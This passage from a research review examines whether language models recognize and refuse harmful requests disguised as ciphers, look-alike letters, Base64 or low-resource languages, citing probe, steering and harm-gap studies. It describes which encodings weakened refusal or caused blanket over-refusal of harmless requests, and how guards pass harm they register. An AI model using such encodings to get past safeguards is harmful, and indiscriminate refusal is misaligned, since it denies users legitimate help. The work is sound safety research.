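A model that writes out its reasoning can decode a message a few letters at a time, as o1 did with its ROT13 request. Each piece of plain text it writes becomes part of its input as ordinary tokens.

Zheng and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that this helps. When their models received text cut into single characters, all three kept more of their performance on questions with written answers than on multiple-choice questions, which they had to answer immediately. Llama-3.1-8B kept 82.7% on the written questions and 76.8% on the multiple-choice ones. The researchers suggest that the models benefited from reading their own normally tokenized output. But the two sets of questions also differed in content, so this is only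 a plausible explanation.

Spelling a word out may also help because ciphers work on letters, and a model doesn't directly see the letters inside a token. When the same Llama model received text as single characters, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym. A model that writes a coded word letter by letter gives itself similar input.

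None of these results measures how much written reasoning improves decoding. For Base64 it is often unnecessary, as the *Base64Bench* scores show.

### Degrees of reading

A model that receives the encoded question about France might identify the text as Base64, recognize that it concerns a capital city, write out the original question exactly, or answer "Paris". A model that can do one of these may fail at another.

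A model can know about a cipher without being able to use it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) notes that all the models it tested knew what a Caesar cipher is, but it still measured decoding separately, using both perfect answers and the share of wrong characters.

A model can recover the gist of disguised text much more often than the exact string. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on *Base64Bench* rises from 75.9% to 91.6% if answers only have to be 95% similar to the correct string. An exact match matters for a password, but a request with one wrong letter usually means the same thing.

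Looser scores can also overstate how much a model understands. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), Gemini and Mistral models rarely decrypted more than 5% of texts exactly, yet scored 0.80 to 0.83 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. BERTScore is often high even for unrelated English sentences, so these models may have understood little. Standard wording around a request can also make a reply up to 90% similar to it in characters even if the harmful part is missing, so *Unread or Unenforced?* also checks how many of the request's content words the reply contains.

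Models seem to learn to follow instructions in disguised text later in training than they learn to read it. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B was almost as good as the instruction-trained version at repeating words split into odd pieces (90.8% against 92.0%). But when the pretrained version had to answer questions split this way, it produced garbled text, sometimes on the right topic. Zheng and colleagues think it was imitating what it read as misspellings, and that instruction training had taught the other version to reply fluently whatever the question looked like.

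An experiment on refusal therefore needs to establish which of these things a model can do. If a model can copy out encoded text but does not treat it as an instruction, its failure to help with a harmful request is not a refusal. A correct answer is not conclusive evidence that the model read the whole question, because a model that made out only "capital" and "France" could still say "Paris".

### Reading and guessing

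*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to stop students from pasting homework into a chatbot by replacing characters in the problems with look-alikes. At first the look-alikes had little effect, because the problems came from a well-known textbook and the models could restore them from memory. Even when the researchers deleted the word "rational" from a problem about a "nonzero rational number", the models put it back.

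The researchers then looked for characters that people read easily but the models could not identify, and used them for details that differed from the textbook. One familiar puzzle begins with an 8-gallon jug. They replaced the 8 with a character that any person would read as 6, and Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. In another problem, they put a look-alike for 7 in front of x, and ChatGPT left it out. They misled both chatbots on all 69 problems in their main test, usually within one or two attempts and by changing about three characters. Because they kept trying until a change worked, the result shows that such characters exist but not how common they are.

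Disguising more of a problem sometimes made it easier to solve. When a sum contained four copies of the same strange 7, ChatGPT read the symbol as π and carried it correctly through the calculation. When the sum contained only one, ChatGPT assumed it was a 1, as in the textbook problem, and solved the wrong problem.

Digits are hard to recover because the surrounding text doesn't show what they should be. Only one common English word fits "c?pital", but almost any number could stand in front of x. Product codes and abbreviations have the same problem. In the Uzbek documents, Ochilov and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B changed codes that were already right, and these changes were among the 1,132 new errors it made. ByT5, with a limit on how much it could change in each line, made 84 new errors.

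Newer models also fill in likely text in place of what is written. Tailor and colleagues changed one letter in each of 58 messages hidden in ordinary sentences, in one case turning "me" into "ne". Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original message 44 times and the altered one 4 times. When they replaced the whole message, the model returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

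## Recognizing harm and refusing it

A model that can read a disguised request may answer it because it does not recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but does not act on it. The harmful answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the model has to learn what harmful requests look like in that form of writing, while in the second, the remedy is to connect the recognition it already has to refusal. Researchers have tried to tell the two failures apart by examining models' activations, mostly with languages that are rare in training data and much less with ciphers.

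### The harmfulness direction

A token's activations at one layer are a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters there, as Jain and colleagues found, the harmfulness direction points from the middle of the harmless group to the middle of the harmful one:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

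Here μ_H is the average activation over a set of harmful prompts, μ_N is the average over harmless ones, and the double bars denote length. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction. A new prompt x with activation h(x) then has the harmfulness score

s(x) = h(x) · v

To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.

Suppose that in two dimensions, harmful prompts average (5, 4) and harmless ones average (2, 0). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt at (4, 3) scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 6.2 than to the harmless average's 1.2.

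The score shows whether the activations carry information about harm. To test whether that information affects what the model does, researchers can add a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering.

The name "harmfulness direction" can be misleading, because the formula captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, v may track the topic instead of the harm. It may also track refusal, since models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the others.

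### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they answered and harmless ones they refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens that chat software adds after the request. They then checked where the mistakes fell relative to two clusters, harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered.

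In the model's internal representations at the end of the request, wrongly answered harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, and wrongly refused harmless requests lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the full prompt, a few tokens later, both groups lay closer to the requests that had received the same kind of response. The model thus seems to register harm as it finishes reading the request, and to determine whether to refuse only after that.

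Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wanted, for example, to make a cake, then asked whether this could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model usually replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not.

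A reader of the LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" answers the question and so is not a refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce words that express refusal, and that the meaning of those words depends on context. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of a request, but it shows less about what the refusal direction represents.

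The angle between the two directions depends on the model and the layer. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions are close together in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which studied attacks spread over several messages, calls the two directions "partially distinct".

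Because recognizing harm and refusing it are separate, a model can recognize harm and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that in some jailbreaks the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high, and they proposed using the harmfulness signal as a safeguard. But they tested persuasion, prompt templates and added strings of characters, all of which leave the request in ordinary language. Their result shows that this kind of failure exists, but it doesn't show that it explains the failures on encoded text.

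### Low-resource languages as a test case

Low-resource languages, which have little text on the web, offer a larger body of evidence. Translating a request keeps its meaning but changes its written form, and safety training probably includes few examples in these languages. Researchers can also translate the same prompts into many languages and compare the results.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and tested several models. They found that the refusal direction was nearly parallel from one language to another. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B cut its compliance with harmful requests in Yoruba, a West African language, from 58% to 28%. Because the direction is so similar across languages, it doesn't explain why models refuse less often in some of them.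 Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which lie closer together in other languages than in English.

The silhouette score measures separation by comparing each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean the groups are better separated. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, followed by the silhouette score.

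| Model | English | German | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% / 0.50 | 3.5% / 0.22 | 82.9% / 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% / 0.39 | 13.5% / 0.24 | 74.0% / 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% / 0.31 | 1.4% / 0.29 | 56.6% / 0.23 |

All three models separate harmful from harmless prompts best in English, as the explanation predicts. But Llama and Qwen separate them better in Yoruba than in German, even though they comply with harmful prompts far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a tight cluster, which raises the silhouette score even if the cluster lies close to the harmless one. That may be right, but then the score is a poor measure of the separation that matters. They also describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm, so the analysis cannot rule out that the model identified the harm earlier.

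Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) dispute the explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested the same three models on an extended version of the dataset with 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The 10 high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, and the 6 low-resource ones, including Yoruba, Swahili and Khmer, each make up less than 0.1%. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the 7 languages in between and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they had not become erratic in general.

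Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages alone and used it to score prompts in the others. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the lowest. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish the two, although its activations did.

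This is strong evidence that some relevant information survives, but it may not all be about harm. Aziz and colleagues calculate their harmfulness direction in nearly the same way that Wang and colleagues calculate their refusal direction. Both groups read their directions at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly information about refusal. A lower score may therefore partly reflect that the model is about to comply. The direction may also capture differences in subject matter, because the harmless prompts come from a general collection of instructions and are not matched to the harmful ones by topic.

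In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, to avoid confusing harm with topic. They tested Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The researchers then reran harmful requests that the model had complied with, adding the harmfulness direction at every step of generation. The model refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless requests. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. They conclude that the difference between languages "is not a failure to detect harm".

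### A shifted score and a fixed threshold

Aziz and colleagues explain why the model stops refusing harmful prompts even if they still outscore harmless ones. In low-resource languages, the scores of harmful prompts shifted downward on average, so fewer prompts reached the range in which the model usually refuses.

For example, suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. In English, five harmful prompts score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and five harmless ones score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones. Now suppose that translation lowers every score by 3. The harmful prompts score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the harmless ones score from −3 to 1. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But only two harmful prompts score above 5, so the model answers the other three. Lowering the threshold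 to 2 for this language would restore the original behavior.

A real model has no single number that triggers refusal, and the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. Still, steering supports the explanation. When Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to Qwen's activations, refusal rose in the low-resource languages, but a larger addition was needed to reach the peak than in high-resource ones. Kompella and Mahajan measured a similar difference in Sarvam-30B, where the distance between average harmful and harmless activations was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages.

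Aziz and colleagues then tried to correct the shift without retraining the models. They trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages and adjusted its threshold for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction. Otherwise, it lowers the prompt's score to avoid needless refusals. They compared this method with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, using the same data for all three.

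The table gives average refusal rates across the three models and six low-resource languages. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates. It resembles the harm gap, except that the harmless prompts do not match the harmful ones. The first row averages the published results for the unmodified models.

| Method | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
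| None | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Recalibration | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

Recalibration improved selectivity by about 20 points. CAST left it almost unchanged, and AdaSteer made it much worse by refusing more than half of the harmless prompts. Since 64 examples are too few to teach a model to recognize harm in a new language, the model must already have had most of the information it needed.

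The 64 examples from the target language mattered more for some models than for others. With a threshold set on high-resource languages only, selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 points in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. With the examples, Llama reached 41.5.

The remaining failures fit the paper's title less well. Gemma still did not refuse some harmful prompts, and the classifier had labelled 93.7% of these harmless. Those look more like failures to recognize harm, although a better classifier might have caught some. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the remaining prompts harmful, but the model did not refuse them even after steering. Llama's remaining failures split about evenly between the two types. A single model can therefore fail in both ways, in proportions that vary between models.

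### The limits of a universal direction

Wang and colleagues had tested only one very low-resource language, Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Complied with harmful requests (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
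| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |

Here separation follows compliance closely, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own Yoruba results do. The Belarusian results also largely fit their theory. The refusal direction in Belarusian was close to the English one, and adding the English direction reduced compliance from about 24% to 1%.

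In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction reduced compliance only to 41% and 43%. The directions Ivanova calculated from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on refusal in any of the four languages she compared, including their own. She concludes that universality is a matter of degree and holds for languages where the model already refuses reasonably well. This makes sense, because a refusal direction is hard to find in a language where the model almost never refuses.

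The most extreme results may also reflect poor comprehension. Ivanova counts every reply that is not a refusal as compliance, so a confused answer in Tajik would count too. The prompts were machine-translated, and Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She was least confident about the Bashkir. If the model or the translator garbled a request, weak separation would be unsurprising. The claim that models recognize harm but fail to act on it is therefore best supported for languages that a model reads fairly well.

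### A test with a cipher

The most direct evidence on ciphers comes from *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), which studied how three small models get from detecting sensitive content to refusing. Each layer of these models has several attention heads, which work in parallel. In each model, Frank found one head in a middle layer that seems to help start a refusal, and called it the gate. Later heads then strengthen the signal.

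Frank looked for the gate by swapping a head's activation between a sensitive prompt and a matching harmless one and measuring how far this shifted the model's likely answer. The effects were small. In Qwen3-8B, putting the harmless activation into the sensitive prompt closed 1.1% of the difference between the prompts, and the opposite swap had a 0.3% effect. The gate is thus one contributor among many, and calling it a gate overstates its measured control.

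Frank next rewrote prompts in a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, and gave the models examples so they could infer the rule. The detection signal, a score along a direction much like the harmfulness direction, fell sharply.

| Model | Gate layer | Layer measured | Plain text | Cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |
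| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |

Frank measured the signal close to the gate in Gemma and Phi. The Qwen figure comes from the layer where that model's signal is strongest, far past its gate, so it is weaker evidence of what the gate receives. Qwen's score on enciphered text was also 56% below the average for benign prompts. If the cipher had only hidden the sensitive content, the score should have been near that average, so the unusual text probably lowered it in other ways too.

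The gate also lost most of its influence under the cipher. Swapping its activation had about 99% less effect than in plain text in Phi and Gemma, and 70% less in Qwen. The models mostly decoded the encoded prompts or treated them as puzzles, and rarely refused.

In Phi, encoded prompts scored about the same as benign ones near the gate, but the signal returned in layers 24 to 29, where they scored higher. One possible explanation is that the model works out the meaning too late. Its layers run in a fixed order, so what layer 25 works out cannot go back to layer 13. Processing a later token doesn't directly solve this, because attention in layer 13 can only use layer 12's output for the earlier tokens. The information can reach layer 13 only through the text the model writes, which passes through every layer again. That would also help explain why o1 could refuse a ROT13 request after decoding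 it in its written reasoning.

Results from Sarvam-30B fit the idea that the timing of the harmfulness signal matters. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 8 of the model's 19 layers, it refused 93% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with. Adding the direction later had much less effect, with refusal rates of 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. These percentages seem to come from only about 15 cases per layer, and the requests were in Indian languages, not ciphers.

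Frank also copied the gate's activation from the plain version of each prompt into the encoded version. An automated check then counted 58 refusals among Phi's 120 replies, compared with none under the cipher alone. The later layers could evidently still produce a refusal once the gate was active. But the copied activation came from the plain prompt, so the experiment does not show that Phi had worked out the encoded request itself. The same test on Qwen produced no refusals, which means little because Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 prompts in plain text.

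The late signal could reflect the recovered meaning of the request or just the work of processing a cipher, and Frank does not claim that it proves understanding. Frank used only one cipher in the main experiment, and ran small exploratory tests of Base64 and Chinese-character substitution on Qwen. The models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters and had to learn the cipher from examples, which other experiments suggest is difficult, so they may not have understood many of the requests.

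*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) shows that probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, can carry over from plain text to a cipher, but only once the model can read the cipher. The researchers tested the probes on harmful requests in five ciphers that are rare in pretraining data. Before the model had learned the ciphers, the probes performed near chance, with AUCs of about 0.57 to 0.67. After the researchers trained the model to read them, the same probes could identify harmful intent without any retraining.

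### False signals in encoded text

A probe can also seem to detect harm in text that the model cannot read. In the prompts behind *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, harmful requests averaged 86 characters and benign ones 74, and length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.65. Longer requests usually stay longer when encoded, so a probe can pick up the difference without any decoding. Researchers also often test a probe on encoded versions of the prompts they trained it on, so it may recognize the individual prompts instead of the harm. The paper withdraws its account of what happens inside the models because of this problem, and leaves open whether information about harm is lost or merely unused.

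*Unread or Unenforced?* measured how much these controls matter, using two guards and 19 kinds of altered text. With an ordinary significance test, probes seemed to detect harm in 17 kinds for one guard and 12 for the other. Accounting for length reduced these counts to 6 and 7. Only 4 remained for each guard when the probe also had to do clearly better than it did on encodings the underlying model could not decode.

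The clearest surviving case was text with invisible characters between the letters. On prompts the probe had never seen, it detected harm in 8 of 100 harmful prompts that one guard nevertheless passed as safe, and in 7 of 100 for the other guard. On prompts the probe had already seen, the counts were 17 and 23. A guard can therefore register harm and still pass the prompt, though much less often than a test on already-seen prompts would suggest. The researchers report the question as unmeasured for genuine ciphers, because a probe's failure to find harm does not prove that the guard missed it.

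Such cues may also have helped *OMNIGUARD* (2025), a harm classifier that uses a model's activations. Its accuracy averaged 86% in 53 natural languages and 73% in 20 "cipher languages".

### How languages and ciphers compare

In both the language and cipher experiments, models refused less often when the harm signal was weaker. In both, supplying the signal from outside could also make a model refuse, although this did not work in every model or language. Much of what a model needs to refuse is therefore present even when it complies.

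Low-resource languages and ciphers differ in how much of the harm signal survives. In most of the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, harmful prompts still scored clearly higher than harmless ones, so a lower threshold could restore many refusals. In Phi, encoded prompts scored about the same as benign ones near the gate, so no threshold there could separate them. If that result holds for other ciphers and models, a model would have to decode the text earlier, write out the decoded text, or check for harm again in its later layers to refuse harmful encoded prompts.

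The difference may arise because models learn a language's words and their meanings in pretraining, but with an unfamiliar cipher they first have to work out which letters stand for which. A similar delay cannot explain the failures in both Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova found that Bashkir's refusal direction most closely resembled the English one in layers 35 to 40, later than the layer 30 she used for English, but Tajik's came closest in layers 20 to 25.

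Look-alike letters and inserted spaces are probably more like a low-resource language than a new cipher. Llama 2 joined a word split into six pieces within about the first fifth of its layers, so the meaning of such text could be available well before a gate in the middle layers. Familiar encodings such as Base64 are harder to classify. Large models can decode them without writing anything out, but nobody has traced the layer at which the meaning appears.

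The evidence on languages is also much stronger because it covers several models and dozens of languages, while the evidence for late arrival in ciphers comes mainly from one model. A fair comparison would put the same requests into a low-resource language and a cipher that the model reads equally well.

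## Whether refusals follow the request or its appearance

Most tests of encoded requests count how many harmful requests the model refuses in some encoding, without examining its internals. A model that refuses everything in that encoding, even a question about the capital of France, scores as well as one that recognizes harm.

### The harm gap

Researchers can tell these two kinds of model apart by the harm gap:

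harm gap = r_H − r_N

The harm gap is r_H − r_N, where r_H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and r_N is the share it refuses of matching harmless requests in the same written form. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a gap of 1. A gap of 0 means that the model refuses both equally often. This is true of a model that refuses everything and of one that refuses nothing, so the two rates matter as well as the gap.

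For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 of 100 harmful requests in plain English and 10 of 100 harmless ones, which gives a harm gap of 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. When the requests were written in look-alike letters, it refused 99 of 100 in each group, so the gap was 0. Counting only the harmful requests would have suggested that the disguise made Llama slightly safer.

These figures come from *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a September 2026 study of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The researchers used 21 letter pairs to replace Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes, left the other letters unchanged, and added a sentence saying the request was encoded this way.

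Few earlier studies had made this comparison. Wei and colleagues used only one control question, which is too few to estimate a refusal rate. The researchers checked eleven papers on disguised requests, and only one reported how often models refused harmless requests in the same disguise.

### Look-alike letters in four models

The table gives the share of requests that each model refused, and the harm gap.

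| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: look-alike | Harmless: plain | Harmless: look-alike | Gap: plain | Gap: look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The four models seem safe and similar if judged only by the harmful look-alike requests. Their refusal rates on these differ by at most 0.08, and four identical models would typically differ by about 0.04 by chance. On the harmless look-alike requests, the rates differ by as much as 0.69. Llama's and Qwen's refusal rates differ by only 0.08 on the harmful look-alikes, but their harm gaps differ by 0.61.

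Mistral refused more than twice as many harmful requests in look-alike letters as in plain English. But its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1 to 63, so it had mostly become more reluctant in general. Its harm gap fell by so little that the change could be due to chance, unlike the falls in the other three models.

When asked to decode and restate the look-alike text, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of harmful requests and about as often on harmless ones, so poor reading does not explain these results. Tülu had the largest difference, with 88% for harmful requests and 78% for harmless ones, but that is too small to account for the 0.34 drop in its harm gap.

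The researchers tried seven encodings, but only look-alike letters passed their checks on all four models. None of the models could read Base64 or a set of invisible characters, and with three other encodings, most models repeated the encoded text too often for a reliable score. Three models could perfectly decode the seventh encoding, Unicode's bold mathematical alphabet. With this alphabet, Qwen's harm gap was 0.77, larger than with look-alikes. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, and Tülu refused 44% and 6%, respectively.

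Tülu refused 95% of harmful requests in plain English but only 44% in bold letters, even though it could still read them. Mismatched generalization predicts this drop. With look-alike letters, the same model made the opposite mistake and refused about half of the harmless requests. An encoding can therefore weaken refusal or make it indiscriminate, and results for one encoding are a poor guide to results for another.

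Mistral could not read the bold letters at all, and the researchers scored all its replies as refusals. It would therefore have gotten a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests.

Guards can make similar mistakes. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five guards on requests rewritten as computer code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the harmful requests both in plain text and as code, but the share of harmless requests it flagged rose from 10% in plain text to 61% as code. Much of its apparent skill at detecting harmful requests in code therefore came from flagging the format.

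### The announcement and the characters

Unlike the plain requests, the look-alike requests contain Cyrillic letters and follow a sentence announcing an encoding. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers added a condition with the announcement in front of ordinary English. Any change between plain text and this condition comes from the announcement, and any further change with the look-alike requests comes from the letters. The table gives the harm gap in each condition, from a new run whose figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.

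| Model | Plain text | Announcement only | Announcement and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Llama lost most of its harm gap when a sentence in front of the requests said they were encoded, even though they were still in ordinary English. It refused 83% of the harmless requests in that condition. The announcement barely affected Qwen's gap, but changing the letters reduced it by 0.25. Tülu's gap shrank more from the announcement than from the changed letters. In Mistral the two changes had opposite effects, though its figure for the announcement alone is less reliable because 38% of its replies in that condition quoted the request.

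The experiment doesn't show why the models differ. Their developers trained them separately, on different data. Llama's safety training may have included attacks that mention encodings, teaching the model to treat such mentions as a warning sign.

The study tests look-alike letters only together with the announcement. With the announcement alone, Llama already refused 83% of harmless requests, which left little room for the letters to increase refusals. Without the announcement, the letters might have a larger effect or almost none.

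*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) comes close to testing the missing condition. The study sent 300 harmful requests to five open models in plain text and in six altered forms, including look-alike letters followed only by an emoji. The models handled 76% of these look-alike requests safely, and 77% of the plain ones. Maddula's counts imply that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave harmful help with more than half of the look-alike requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, where the announcement came first, Mistral refused 91%. The two studies used different requests and scoring rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the announcement causes much of the blanket refusal.

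### A published training pipeline

The four models differ in too many ways to show what safety training does to the harm gap. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a cleaner test because the institute published its training recipe and the version of the model from the end of each stage. The first stage trained the model on example answers, the second on comparisons between better and worse answers, and the third on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers ran the same 200 requests on all three versions.

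| Measure | Examples | Comparisons | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Look-alike: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Look-alike: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Look-alike: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Distance between the gaps | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

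The harm gap in plain text rose from 0.55 to 0.80, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. To reduce such refusals, Tülu's training data includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The look-alike gap rose by nearly the same amount, from 0.20 to 0.46, so the difference between the two gaps barely changed. The researchers conclude that the pipeline improved behavior on encoded text but did not fix that difference.

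That conclusion depends on measuring the difference by subtraction. As a proportion, the look-alike gap grew from 36% of the plain-text gap to 58%, which looks like partial repair. The difference also widened in the second stage, when the plain-text gap grew most, and narrowed in the third, when the plain-text gap barely changed. With 100 requests of each kind, these changes are too uncertain to attribute to particular training methods.

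Testing only harmful requests would have missed almost all of this. The refusal rate on harmful look-alike requests fell from 0.99 to 0.94, which could be chance, while the harm gap rose by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38). The plain-text comparison is equally necessary. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers saw refusals of harmless encoded requests fall from stage to stage and took this as a sign that training was repairing the damage. They withdrew the claim after finding that refusals of harmless plain requests had fallen just as much.

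### Errors that make models look safer

The researchers list twelve defects in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. They argue that this happened because a broken test usually makes an attack appear to fail, and nobody looks for faults in a reassuring result.

Echoes are the clearest example. A model that doesn't know what to do with an encoded prompt often repeats it. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal, and told it to count replies that only repeated the prompt as refusals. To test the effect of this instruction, they gave the judge 1,500 pieces of encoded text with no reply attached, and it classified every one as a refusal. They then recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and rejected any result where the gap changed too much. For Llama with look-alike letters, 11 harmful and 26 harmless requests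 had produced echoes, but leaving them out changed the gap by only 0.002.

The judge also counted irrelevant replies as refusals, and the echo check does not remove those. Two other language models relabelled a sample of 200 replies and, after weighting, classed 49% and 63% of the judged refusals as echoes or irrelevant replies. The harm gap of zero still shows that Llama's responses did not depend on whether the request was harmful, but some of the 99 refusals counted in each group may have been failures to give a relevant answer.

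Other studies count an irrelevant reply as a successful attack. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters on harmful requests in Arabic and in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters and digits). On average, the models refused 93.2% of the Arabic requests and 25.4% of the Arabizi ones. If every non-refusal counted as a bypass, Arabizi would appear to defeat safety training about three-quarters of the time. But 64.2% of the Arabizi replies were off topic, and only 5.0% dealt with the request. Specific harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of replies for any combination of model and rewritten form.

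Bin Safi also found that a model may correctly identify a request's meaning when asked about it but not use that meaning when replying. Qwen3-4B picked the correct meaning of an Arabizi request from four similar options 78.5% of the time, yet it refused only 5% of such requests and mostly replied off topic. A decoding check like the one in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* therefore shows that a model can read a request, but not that it did so when it responded.

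A model can score as safest when it doesn't understand the request. In Maddula's study, the models gave harmful help with 343 plain requests, counting each model separately. When the same requests were encoded in Base64 with an instruction to decode them, the models gave no harmful help. Only 34 of the replies handled the request safely, while 299 misunderstood it and 10 were too garbled to classify. Mistral, for example, answered a request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce. A human checker was less inclined than the automated judge to call a reply a misunderstanding, so 299 may be somewhat too high.

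Some papers still present results of this kind as evidence of robustness. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its training method holds up under Base64 and ROT13. But the ROT13 attack's success rate was zero in all five models both before and after training, so that test could not show an improvement. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* is more careful and leaves out ROT13, which its models could not decode.

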